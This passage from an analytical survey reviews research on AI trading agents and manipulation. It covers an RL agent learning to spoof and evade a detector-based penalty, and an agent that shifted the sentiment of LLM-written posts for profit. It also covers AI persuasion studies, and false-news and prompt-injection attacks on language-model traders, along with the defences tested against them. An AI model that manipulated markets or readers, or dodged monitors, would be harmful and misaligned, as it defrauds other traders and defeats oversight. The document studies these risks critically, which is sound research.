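Byrd generated the detector's training data by running the hand-written spoofer alongside the honest traders in the same simulator. Byrd cut every trader's activity into sequences of 20 actions and labelled a sequence as spoofing if the spoofer had produced it. This gave 2.6 million sequences, about 3% of them spoofing. The final detector misclassified only 37 of the roughly 522,000 sequences that Byrd had kept out of its training.

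The network needed only two facts about each action: whether the trader was placing or cancelling an order, and whether the order was to buy or to sell. Adding prices and quantities did not improve its accuracy, which is odd because spoofing misleads other traders through the size of an order and its closeness to the best price. The network had evidently learned to recognise one program's pattern of actions, which was enough in a market where that program was the only spoofer.

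Byrd tried two ways of using the score *θ*. The first reduces the reward for a profitable sale:

$$r' = r\,(1 - \theta)$$

If the agent makes $1,000 and the detector scores its last 20 actions at 0.8, the agent learns as though it had made $200.

The other method, action reranking, is applied when the agent chooses an action. It adds each possible action to the agent's recent history, scores the resulting sequence, and shrinks the action's estimated value by the same factor. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 2 and 1. The agent chooses at random but favours higher values, and under Byrd's formula it would pick the first action 73% of the time. If that action would complete a sequence with a score of 0.9, its value shrinks to 0.2 and the agent would pick it only 31% of the time.

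Both methods sharply reduced the score, as the daily averages show:

| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Average result of the slower book readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions, no penalty | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Reduced reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the penalised agents made good profits without learning to spoof. They earned about a third as much as the unpenalised agent with orders of 2,500 shares, and they no longer had catastrophic losses.

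### Whether the penalty removed the spoofing

The last column makes that conclusion doubtful. The book readers lost far less than they had against the unpenalised agent, but still nearly 50 times as much as they did alongside the restricted agent, so the penalised agents were still doing something that misled them on a large scale.

Several explanations are possible. The agents may have spoofed occasionally, since an average score of 0.043 could mean that the detector rated about one sequence in 23 as certain spoofing and the rest as innocent. They may have found a pattern of orders that had a similar effect but different timing. Or they may have posted large buy orders that they were willing to have filled, which also change the imbalance. Byrd equates spoofing with a high detector score, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these cases. One way to distinguish them would be to borrow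 Wang and Wellman's method of paired runs, replaying the same market without the agent's unfilled orders to see how much of its profit disappears.

The penalty was also mild. It multiplied profit by a number between 0 and 1, which cannot turn a profit into a loss, so even perfectly recognised spoofing was no worse for the agent than doing nothing. By a rough calculation from the averages, the unpenalised agent's $61,764, multiplied by one minus its score of 0.755, would still count as about $15,100, many times what the restricted agent earned. The agent trained on reduced rewards made $19,987 with a score of 0.072, which counts as about $18,500. The penalty made that agent's behaviour more rewarding than open spoofing, but did not make honest trading the most rewarding option.

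A larger penalty would help only to the extent that the detector is reliable. In Cartea's (2020) model, an investor weighs the gains from spoofing against the expected fine, spoofing less as that fine rises and stopping altogether once it is high enough. The expected fine depends on both the amount and the chance of being caught. If a spoof earns $100 and carries a 10% chance of a $2,000 fine, it loses $100 on average. An agent that alters its orders until the chance is 2% makes $60 on average. An agent in training can try thousands of such changes and learn from the score each time. Byrd's agents could do little to disguise their spoofing because their order sizes were fixed, so the experiment was a weak test of this danger. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the detector recognises.

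### Detectors and manipulators that adapt

Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, studied that danger by letting a manipulator and a detector adapt to each other. The manipulator learned to make its orders resemble those of an ordinary market maker, and the researchers suggest using such disguised examples to train better detectors. A detector's accuracy on known cases therefore overstates the protection it gives once manipulators respond to it. However, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, the spoofing became less effective as it evaded more refined detectors, so a detector can be useful even if it never catches the manipulator.

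Several agents working together are harder to detect, because one could place the misleading orders while another makes the profitable trade. Warlick notes that an overseer who does not know which accounts cooperate would have to test every combination of them. Twenty accounts have more than a million combinations. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose, but have not tested, detectors at three levels: beside each agent, across a whole firm, and at the regulator. A firm knows which agents it runs and can examine their orders together, which greatly reduces the number of combinations to test.

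Recent detection research uses more of the order book than Byrd's detector did. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) looks for patterns across several price levels. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimate whether an order could move the price enough for a spoofer to profit, and find that 31% of large orders on cryptocurrency exchanges could. This measures the opportunity to spoof, and many of those orders were probably honest. But the estimate doesn't depend on whether an order resembles a known spoofer's, so an agent cannot lower it merely by changing the timing of its orders. Fixed rules are easier to evade, and Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, found order-splitting schedules that evaded the fixed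 rules they used.

Removing actions is more dependable than penalising them. Byrd's restricted agent could not leave an order in the book or cancel one, so it could not spoof, and its detector score was almost zero. It still made money on 95% of days. The restriction would suit a program that only needs to buy or sell for a client, but a market maker has to post and cancel orders to do its job.

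## A trader that learned to write social media posts

An agent that can write to other traders could still mislead them even if it could not post and cancel orders. In a pump and dump, the classic scheme of this kind, someone buys an asset, promotes it with false or exaggerated claims, and sells it to the people who believed them. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study of automated investment agents in cryptocurrency, cites research by Xu and Livshits on cryptocurrency pump and dumps, in which the price collapses soon after it rises and late buyers lose money.

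After the spoofing experiment, Byrd tested whether a learning agent would discover a similar tactic. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* describes a trading agent that uses deep reinforcement learning and controls a language model, which posts to a feed other traders read. Byrd believes it is the first agent to combine the two. Its only goal was to maximise its reward, and Byrd concludes that it learned to manipulate the mood of its posts for profit. The experiment shows how such behaviour could arise but provides only weak evidence that it did.

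### From a number to a post

About every 30 seconds, the agent receives its holdings, its open orders and 20 snapshots of the order book taken five seconds apart. It then outputs two numbers. The first ranges from −2 to 2, and the simulator multiplies it by 1,000 to get the number of shares to buy or sell. The agent may hold at most 1,000 shares or be short at most 1,000 (shares it has sold and must later buy back), so a single order can take it from one limit to the other.

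The second number, from −1 to 1, is the agent's sentiment towards the stock. The system turns it into words such as "extremely negative" or "neutral" and inserts them into a prompt for Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. The prompt gives the model the role of an opinionated stock analyst, lists recent orders, states how the analyst feels, and asks for a post that includes any relevant knowledge of the company. It does not mention the agent's holdings or ask for anything false. After one very high sentiment output, the model wrote a post predicting a "MAJOR MOONSHOT" for Apple.

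The agent learns by TD3, a relative of Q-learning for actions that can take any value in a range. One neural network chooses the two outputs, and two others each estimate the long-run reward of that choice. Training moves both estimates towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \min(Q_1, Q_2)$$

As in Q-learning, *r* is the latest reward and *γ* is the discount factor, here 0.99. The reward is the percentage change in the value of the agent's portfolio since its last action. *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the two estimates for the situation that followed. Using the lower estimate corrects a tendency to overrate actions.

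During training, Byrd adds random noise to both outputs so that the agent explores. Suppose the agent owns 1,000 shares and the noise raises its sentiment from 0.1 to 0.6. If another trader reads the more positive post and buys, and the price rises by 2 cents, the agent's portfolio gains $20. After enough experiences like this, the agent will choose a higher sentiment in similar situations. Because the gain arrives within a minute or two, the agent can link it to the post much more easily than it could link buying a contract to moving a benchmark later. An agent that learned this way on a real social network would publish many posts with partly random sentiment before it had learned anything.

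### The reader and its feed

The second trader, which Byrd calls the sentiment agent, acts about once a minute and follows a fixed rule. It takes a random sample of the posts that have appeared since its last action. RoBERTa, a language model that classifies text, labels each post positive, neutral or negative, with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The reader then scores each label *l* by adding up the confidences of the posts that carry it:

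$$h(l) = \sum_{\text{posts labelled } l} c$$

The reader takes the label with the highest score as its mood and trades on the assumption that the price will move the same way. Suppose the sample has two positive posts with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and two negative ones with 0.9 and 0.7. The negative score is 1.6 and the positive score is 1.5, so the reader sells. One more positive post with a confidence of 0.9 would raise the positive score to 2.4, and the reader would buy instead.

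Byrd kept the feed offline to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud. Llama wrote the feed's other posts from real market data. For every minute of trading, Byrd picked 100 recorded orders at random and gave Llama the ten orders that preceded each one. Llama wrote posts in the voices of an analyst, who formed an opinion from those orders, and a day trader, whose mood matched the direction of the next order. This produced more than 500,000 posts. They contained a little useful information, since the reader made an average of $10.91 a day when it traded on them without the learning agent present.

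The market consisted of five days of recorded Nasdaq orders for shares in eight companies (Apple, AMD, Amazon, Google, Intel, Nvidia, Palantir and Tesla) and for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The simulated exchange replayed every recorded order alongside the two programs' orders. The programs' trades could change the order book, but the traders who had placed the recorded orders could not react.

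In each run, the agent practised five times on one hour of trading, and Byrd then tested it on the same hour. The "daily" profits therefore cover only one hour of the day.

### Profits with and without posts

Byrd ran each trader alone, then both together without posts from the agent, and finally both together with posts. There were 180 runs in each of the two combined settings. These are the average daily results across the nine symbols:

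| Setting | Learning agent | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Each trader alone | $518.11 | $10.91 |
| Together, agent does not post | $532.87 | −$17.30 |
| Together, agent posts | $803.04 | −$19.75 |

Posting raised the agent's average profit by $270, or about 50%. The reader's losses grew by only $2.45, or 14%. Sharing a market with the agent had already cost the reader about $28 before the agent posted anything.

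The averages hide large differences between symbols:

| Symbol | Change in agent's profit with posts | Change in reader's result |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | +$762 | −$7 |
| Nvidia | +$521 | +$16 |
| Tesla | +$518 | +$8 |
| SPY | +$464 | +$22 |
| Apple | +$323 | +$1 |
| Amazon | +$312 | −$58 |
| Intel | +$22 | −$2 |
| Palantir | −$48 | +$8 |
| Google | −$443 | −$10 |

The agent earned more in seven of the nine symbols when it was posting, but the reader also did better in five of them, including three of the four in which the agent gained most. The increase in the reader's losses came entirely from Amazon. Without it, the reader's average result would have improved by about $4. The 14% figure is therefore poor evidence that the posts harmed the reader.

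Since every trade has two sides, nearly all of the agent's extra $270 must have come from the replayed orders. If the posts made the reader buy, its purchases may have raised the price slightly, and the agent could then have sold to recorded buyers at higher prices. The price would not have had to move far, because the agent acts about 120 times in an hour. That makes $270 equal to $2.25 per action, or about a fifth of a cent per share on a full holding of 1,000 shares.

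The agent might not make even these small gains in a real market. Real buyers could lower their bids, and the simulation included no trading fees. If the agent traded 1,000 shares every 30 seconds, a fee of about two-thirds of a cent per share would have wiped out its profit.

### Whether the gain could be chance

The agent's results varied enormously from run to run. Within a symbol, the standard deviation of its daily profit was typically about $1,870, whether or not it posted. Byrd reports no significance test, but the published figures allow a rough one. With 180 runs in each setting, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

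$$\sqrt{\frac{1870^2}{180} + \frac{1870^2}{180}} \approx 197$$

The gain of $270 is about 1.4 standard errors. If posting had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. Researchers usually want that probability to be below one in 20, which would require a difference of about 2 standard errors.

This calculation treats the runs as independent and unpaired, and neither assumption is quite right. All the runs used the same 45 pairings of stock and day. Comparing results with and without posts on the same pairing would remove the differences between good and bad hours, and might make the effect clearer. But repeated runs on one hour probably resemble each other, so 180 runs may contain much less information than 180 separate days would. A paired comparison could therefore find either stronger or weaker evidence.

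The published averages allow a crude comparison of each symbol with itself. The nine changes average $270, with a standard error of about $123. The gain is therefore 2.2 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 2.3 for nine values. Even this may overstate the evidence, because most of the nine are technology shares that tend to move together.

The runs without posts also show how noisy the results are. When Byrd added the reader to the market without any posts, the agent's average profit rose by $662 in Tesla and fell by $400 in AMD. The gain from posting was largest in AMD, but about half of it only made up for that $400 fall.

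### What the experiment left out

Byrd tested the posting agent only on the hours it had trained on. When the agent traded alone, without posts, it made $518 on those hours but only $20 on a later half-hour of the same day. Most of its original profit evidently came from learning the price movements of one hour. The posts may also have suited only the hours in which the agent learned to write them. Still, the training data is a reasonable place to start for Byrd's aim, which was to study how the two traders interact.

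A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with random posts. Any extra posts could change when the reader trades, and the agent might profit from those changes even if it didn't match the mood of its posts to its position. Running the same market with randomly chosen moods would show how much of the gain depended on the agent's choices.

Byrd also doesn't report whether the agent's posts correlate with its holdings. In a pump and dump, the agent should post cheerfully while it owns shares and then sell them. In the reverse scheme, it would post gloomily while it holds a short position and then buy. The simulator produces figures for both posts and holdings at every step, so checking should be easy. Without that check, the results don't show whether the agent ran a pump and dump or exploited the reader in some other way. Byrd writes only that the agent "potentially" carries out a pump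 and dump.

Byrd does not give the size of the reader's sample or say whether the agent's posts had priority, so it is also unclear how often the reader saw them. The agent wrote about two posts a minute, while the prepared feed supplied roughly 200 if each set of orders produced one analyst post and one trader post. If the reader sampled them all evenly, only about 1% of what it read came from the agent. A sample of 20 posts would then include one of the agent's in about one reading in five, which makes a 50% gain in profit hard to explain.

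The reader could not protect itself, because its rule never changed however much it lost. Byrd suggests replacing this reader with a learning agent that decides when the feed is worth using. Future studies could then find how much manipulation it takes for readers to start ignoring the feed, as some of Wang and Wellman's traders did with the order book.

### A scheme split between two programs

The experiment is still important because it divided the work between a learning agent and a language model. The agent chose the moods, but it had no information that its second output became text or that anybody would read it. The language model wrote the text without any information about the agent's holdings or profit. If the two together did carry out a pump and dump, neither had a plan to do so.

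The false claims came from the language model. One post complained that somebody had sold 10,000 shares within minutes, which had not happened, and accused other traders of running a pump and dump. Another claimed that its author was selling short while waiting for the price to bounce, which makes no sense because a short seller loses money when the price rises. The reader used only the mood of each post, so a false post earned the agent neither more nor less than a true one with the same mood.

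An overseer would learn little from the instructions, because the learning agent's goal is ordinary profit and the prompt asks for ordinary commentary. The posts also look much like the rest of the feed. The overseer would need a record of each post alongside the agent's position and trades at that moment. The firm that runs the agent can keep such a record, whereas a social network has only the posts and an exchange has only the orders.

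The firm could also remove the incentive by having a separate program choose the mood of its posts, instead of the part of the system that learns from profit. That program would use public information and have no access to the firm's holdings. Byrd suggests controlling the timing and content of posts through normative reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to follow norms as well as seek reward. The spoofing experiment used a similar approach, and its results depended on a detector that could recognise spoofing. Misleading posts are likely to be harder to detect, because the same words can be honest or manipulative depending on what the writer owns and knows.

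The division of labour would weaken if training also changed the language model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated audiences. For social media, each model wrote two posts about a news article, 20 simulated users chose the one they preferred, and the model trained on the winners. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to between 4.0% and 4.8% for one model, depending on the training method, and fell from 7.8% to between 5.5% and 6.6% for the other. In sales pitches, both models misrepresented products slightly more often after training.

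Rewarding a model for its writing's effect on readers can therefore make it less truthful, but does not always. El and Zou rewarded approval rather than trading profit, so their results do not show what a model would write if it could earn money from a price change. Such a model would at least have an incentive to choose both the facts and the mood of its posts to move the price.

### Persuading people

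Byrd's reader was a simple program, so its reactions reveal little about human investors. Recent evidence on human readers comes mostly from conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants discussed political issues or charitable giving with either a person or a current language model. The models changed political attitudes by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and the language model raised them by 21.3%.

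The models' advantage came largely from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

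These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so the results do not show that a single short post by a model would persuade investors better than one by a person. An agent could recover some of the advantage by publishing many posts or replying to everyone who answers. Most of the effect on political attitudes had disappeared five to ten months later, but in a pump and dump, people only have to believe the claims until the agent has sold.

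*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a language model could sway investment choices. Participants in Britain, the United States and India divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one, both fictitious. Some then chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly favoured one of the funds, while others read cards with arguments for one side. Afterwards, participants could stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. People who had chatted with the model were more likely to reverse their preference and to stake money. The study also covered health and public policy, but the model had its greatest effect in finance.

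In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as creating false urgency. In another, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive. In the finance task, both versions were about equally likely to reverse people's preferences and to get them to stake money. A filter that looks for manipulative language could therefore miss text that is just as effective. However, Akbulut and colleagues compared a conversation with static cards, so some of the effect may come from a chat being more engaging. They did not test posts written for a wide audience.

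### Reach and trust

Since 2025, researchers studying how agents learn to manipulate prices have mostly looked at trades, as Tsaknaki and colleagues did. The closest later work to Byrd's is *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a society of traders who communicate over a social network. Unlike Byrd's reader, these traders have limited attention and trust some senders more than others. The researchers added harmful agents that ran a pump and dump. They counted a run as a collapse if harmful information spread widely and came with either a severe price distortion or a severe shortage of willing buyers and sellers.

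In a society of 100, about five harmful agents (4.7%) were enough to make a collapse as likely as not. In a society of 2,000, it took about 44 (2.2%), so a single agent with one account would have had little effect there unless it had an unusually large audience. Doubling the average number of connections between traders lowered the share needed by 1.7 percentage points. Making individual traders more willing to follow others had no clear effect.

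Reach therefore mattered more than how easily each reader was swayed, which suggests that an overseer should watch how many accounts an agent controls and how many people or programs follow them. Zhang and colleagues designed the harmful agents to manipulate, so the experiment does not strengthen the evidence that profit alone leads an agent to pump and dump. In addition, most of the traders followed fixed rules, and language models controlled only a few.

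According to *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), 19% of retail investors across 13 countries already use AI tools to choose or adjust their investments. The study tested seven leading models on 12 investment scenarios and found them better than people at recognising fraud. An investor who uses such a model to read posts might reject an implausible claim that Byrd's reader would have counted as good news. But if many traders rely on similar models, a false post that the models fail to detect could move all of those traders at once. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines this danger.

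## Trading programs that read the news, from the false tweet of 2013 to language-model traders

A false post can distort a market only if somebody trades on it, and Byrd's simulated market included a reader that always traded on false posts. Real trading programs were already reading news and social media in 2013, when a false tweet briefly moved the whole American stock market. Many only looked for particular words. Language models can work out what a report claims and which company it concerns, but in recent tests they still often acted on false reports.

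### The false tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. KQED (2013) reports that the tweet went out at 1:07 p.m. in New York and that the main stock indexes lost 1% within minutes. According to the Press Herald, prices fell for two minutes and began to climb again after the Associated Press said the report was false.

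KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the fall took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Traders probably sold far less than that. A company's market value is its latest share price multiplied by all its shares, so a 1% fall in the price lowers the value of every share, including those that nobody traded.

A program probably started the selling. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, attributed the fall to an algorithm that searched supposedly reliable news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Programmers and traders thought a fairly small firm might have run it, but regulators had not identified the firm almost two weeks later. Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks* cites Irene Aldridge, a hedge fund consultant, who said that many trading systems just counted positive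 and negative words. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, notes that less than a year earlier the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted such a crash, caused by a hacked news site and automated retweets.

It is much less clear how much trading programs contributed to the fall. R&D World reports that Twitter users shared the false tweet 4,000 times in less than five minutes, and that nobody knows for sure what caused the crash. Some people may have sold after reading the tweet, and some programs may have sold only because prices were falling. To separate these causes, an investigator would need the exchange's record of orders and each firm's record of what its programs had read before they sold.

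### The false headline of 2025

People played a more visible part in the false report of 7 April 2025. According to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025), stocks were mostly down 2% to 4% that morning as investors worried about President Trump's new tariffs. Then a post on X claimed that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. The claim seems to have come from someone misinterpreting a television interview, according to the Associated Press' *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets before White House denied it* (2025).

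Michigan Public (2025) describes how the claim spread. About a minute after the first post, an account called Walter Bloomberg, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, repeated the claim to more than 850,000 followers. Analysts discussed it on the business channel CNBC, and Reuters published it, citing CNBC. Between 10:08 and 10:18 a.m., the market's value swung by $2.4 trillion.

Estimates of the rise in the S&P 500 range from nearly 6% (The Journal, an Irish outlet) to over 7% (Roberts, 2025, in *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*). The estimates may differ because they use different starting points. The index lost nearly all the gain after the White House denied the report. CNBC took about 20 minutes to correct its story on air, according to PolitiFact, and Reuters withdrew its story.

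In a timeline that Axios circulated, CNBC mentioned the headline at about 10:14 to explain a rise that was already under way. The first buyers must have acted on the posts or on the rising price. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading. The trading programs could have read the headline or followed the price. They probably made the rise faster, but people wrote the false claim, spread it and broadcast it. Nobody has shown how much of the buying came from programs and how much from people.

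Neither event is known to have been manipulation for profit, but the 2025 rise lasted long enough for a trader who knew the report was false to profit from it. Someone with $100,000 in an index fund could have sold near the peak for about $106,000, then bought the same holding back within half an hour for little more than $100,000.

### Testing language-model traders

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested how language-model traders respond to false information. The researchers replayed prices from October 2025 for about 100 stocks in the Nasdaq-100 index and gave each agent $5,000. One type of agent decided which tools to use and when to trade, while the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. The researchers gave the agents invented crises and breakthroughs in place of the original news and social media posts, but left the prices unchanged.

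| Agent | News supplied | Return for the month | Average share of portfolio in largest holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own tools | None added | 7.81% | 26% |
| Chooses its own tools | Genuine | 11.59% | 43% |
| Chooses its own tools | False | 5.26% | 41% |
| Follows fixed steps | False | 5.83% | 13% |

False news cost the first agent about $317 compared with genuine news. Both kinds of news led it to hold a riskier, less diversified portfolio.

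Yan and colleagues conclude that the fixed sequence of steps partly protected the second agent, whose return they describe as close to normal. That is hard to reconcile with their other experiments, in which this type of agent earned only about 1% with accurate information. The agent did spread its money across many stocks, which limits the effect of any one false story. The fixed steps did not protect it when the researchers falsified its record of its own holdings, and it kept selling shares it did not have and lost 61%.

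The results cover one month and ignore trading costs. Yan and colleagues do not name the language models the agents use. Profit is also an indirect measure of deception, since a deceived agent can still make money by luck.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* measures deception by recording whether a false report changes a trading agent's decision. Its main agent is a short program built around GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. The agent receives prices, indicators computed from past prices, its current position and a news feed, and returns a decision to buy, sell or hold. The researchers recorded its decisions on 15 American stocks, then added an invented item to the feed and asked again. They collected about 10,000 decisions in all. The imagined attacker could post in public but had no access to the agent. In 150 repeats without false news, no decision changed, so random variation does not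 explain the results.

False information changed 62% of decisions, while commands hidden in the text, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, changed only 14%. The agent is meant to treat news as evidence, so it can act on a false report without breaking any of its rules. Invented events changed the most decisions, at 79%, and vague claims about the market's mood changed the fewest, at 51%. In a separate test based on events that often move prices, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker intended.

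The agent judged reports largely by their style. One false claim succeeded every time when it was worded like urgent or well-sourced news, but never after the researchers removed that wording. The agent did check which company a report was about, and false news about a different company changed only 7% of decisions. Adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines to the feed did not protect the agent, although none of them contradicted the false claim.

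In most of the tests, the researchers labelled the false item as adversarial, which should have made the agent more careful. They also compared four models with and without the label, using 12 of the most effective false reports:

| Model | Decisions changed, with label | Decisions changed, without label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
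| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have appeared immune in a test that used only labelled items. In another comparison that used labelled items, five strong attacks changed 45% of the decisions of GPT-5, a reasoning model, and 44% of those of the older GPT-4o. These models are not among the most capable of late 2026, and newer ones may resist attacks better. The researchers focused on cheap, fast models because an advantage from news lasts only seconds or minutes.

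The 62% figure also depends on the agent and the stock. The rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. In a smaller test, a cautious trading style reduced the rate from 70% to 28%. The researchers mention a similar study, AutoRedTrader, in which attacks on agents trading Bitcoin succeeded 27% of the time.

A trading agent can make more money when it is deceived. In a two-month replay of six stocks, an agent with $10,000 of its own money ended up an average of $1,309 better off when it was repeatedly fed false good news than it would have been without it. Most of that gain came from Micron, whose price happened to rise. Repeated false bad news left the agent an average of $309 worse off. An owner who watches only the agent's profits could therefore miss that somebody else is choosing its trades.

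### Defences that helped

Yan and colleagues tested no defences. *Fake News, Real Crashes* compares three ways of dividing the decision among several language-model agents, using eight stocks and one example of each type of attack:

| Structure | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, which advises the trader | 9% |
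| Three analysts debate, then a trader decides | 74% |

With an aggregator, the trader received a cautious summary that weighed the false report against the other analysts' assessments and the real indicators. In the debate, the analysts repeated the false story to each other until it looked like a consensus. Adding agents therefore helped only when one of them had to check the evidence.

The aggregator did well, but without false news only one of the eight stocks led to a trade, so the test hardly shows how the structure handles genuine urgent news. A true report of a sudden event could be worded exactly like a false one. If the aggregator makes the trader equally cautious about both, the agent is safer but may miss the news that its owner wants it to trade on.

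The researchers also propose waiting for independent confirmation. The confirmation would have to come from a separate original source, since counting outlets would not have exposed the tariff story. Reuters cited CNBC, and CNBC had repeated what was on X. Another untested proposal is to limit how much a single unconfirmed report can change the agent's position. This is probably more dependable because it works even when nobody can tell whether the report is true. The agent in the study had $20,000 to spend and typically spent about $16,000 of it after a false report of good news. A limit of 10% of the $20,000 would have reduced that to $2,000.

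### From one agent to a market

One purchase of $16,000 would barely move the price of a large company. Many agents could move it if they read the same feed, run on the same few models and react in the same way. Suppose *N* agents each trade *V* dollars, a fraction *b* of them buy, and a fraction *s* sell. The net amount they buy is

$$F = N\,V\,(b - s)$$

With 10,000 agents trading $16,000 each, the result depends mainly on how far they agree:

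| Reaction to the report | Net purchases |
|---|---|
| All buy | $160 million |
| 60% buy, the rest do nothing | $96 million |
| 60% buy, 40% sell | $32 million |
| Each chooses at random between buying and selling | Typically about $1.6 million either way |

When the agents choose at random, most of their orders cancel out. The typical imbalance is then *V* times the square root of *N*, or 1% of what they would buy if they all agreed. A $2,000 limit per trade would cut every figure in the table to one eighth.

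How far $96 million of purchases moves a price depends on the stock and how quickly the orders arrive. Agents that check the news once a day would spread their purchases over hours, giving market makers time to find sellers. Agents that react within seconds could use up the available sell orders. An attacker, or a trading agent that wrote the post itself, could then sell them stock it had bought beforehand.

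No experiment has yet shown this happening. *TradeTrap* and *Fake News, Real Crashes* each follow one portfolio at a time using recorded prices, which do not respond to the agent's orders. *Fake News, Real Crashes* says it does not model price impact and leaves open how many agents would cause a crash. In a real market, the first purchases would make later ones more expensive, which might discourage some agents and attract others that follow trends.

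The assumption that the agents would all react alike is also uncertain. The four models in the table above responded to many of the same false reports, which supports the assumption. But the main agent's reaction depended strongly on what it had planned to do. A false panel of indicators changed 91% of its decisions when it had planned to do nothing and only 12% when it had planned to buy. Real agents have different holdings, instructions and sources of news, so even copies of one model could react differently.

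### When copies of one model disagree

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper from May 2026, found that copies of one language model can disagree even when they receive identical instructions. The researchers created a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom had to choose between withdrawing and staying. An investor who withdraws receives 1 immediately. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, which leaves less for everyone else. If *W* other investors withdraw, one who stays receives

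$$\frac{50 - 1.25W}{50 - W} \times 2\theta$$

Here *θ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. When *θ* is 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody else withdraws, slightly more than 1 if 13 others withdraw, and slightly less than 1 if 14 do. So the best choice depends on what the others will do.

Each of the 30 investors was a separate copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with its randomness setting at zero. They all withdrew when *θ* was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.77, because in those ranges one choice was better whatever the others did. Between those values, some withdrew and some stayed. In their written reasoning, they correctly worked out how many withdrawals would make staying unprofitable, but some expected the rest to stay while some prepared for the worst.

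This is evidence against the simplest version of the herding argument, in which the same model always makes the same trade. It may be less reassuring about false news. A report of a disaster at a company can make selling look right whatever other investors do, and the copies made the same choice in situations like that.

The investors also reasoned alike when Anand and colleagues hid the true value of *θ* and gave each investor a slightly different estimate. Every investor decided to withdraw if its estimate fell below a certain threshold. With *θ* at 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, only because their estimates differed. A false report that lowered all the estimates could presumably push many of them below the threshold at once.

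Q-learning investors, trained over 500,000 rounds, agreed more readily. In one version of the experiment, *θ* was the probability that the fund paid out at all. The learning investors withdrew at values of *θ* up to about 0.85, although above 0.77 staying was better on average whatever the others did. Each time the fund failed, they lowered their estimate of the value of staying, and as they explored less, they had fewer chances to correct it. Programs can therefore all make the same mistake without reading any news, because they learned from similar losses.

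Prices can become distorted even when trading agents disagree. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) simulated markets in which language-model agents' own orders set the price, including markets where all 20 agents used the same model. The agents disagreed about future prices and traded more when they disagreed more. They also tended to expect recent price rises to continue, and some of the markets developed bubbles. Introducing a false headline into such a market would test how the agents' reactions to it move the price, which the studies of single portfolios leave out.

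Anand and colleagues recommend trading halts that work whatever kind of AI investors use, and want supervisors to collect data on which kinds are in use. To judge the danger from false news, supervisors would also need to know which news feeds the agents read, what assets they hold and how much each is allowed to trade on a single report.

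## Traders that coordinate without exchanging messages

The investors in the fund experiment had to guess what the others would do. Trading agents that meet repeatedly in the same market have more information, because they see prices that the others' orders helped to set. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals hold back from competing without any agreement or message between them. According to Goldstein, people are thought to find this difficult, which is why regulators have looked for communication or intent. He and two colleagues tested whether it is easier for learning agents.

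*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports that Q-learning agents in a simulated market made larger profits than they would have made by competing. They did so for one of two different reasons, depending on how noisy the market was. In July 2025 the *American Economic Review* asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit the paper.

### The simulated market

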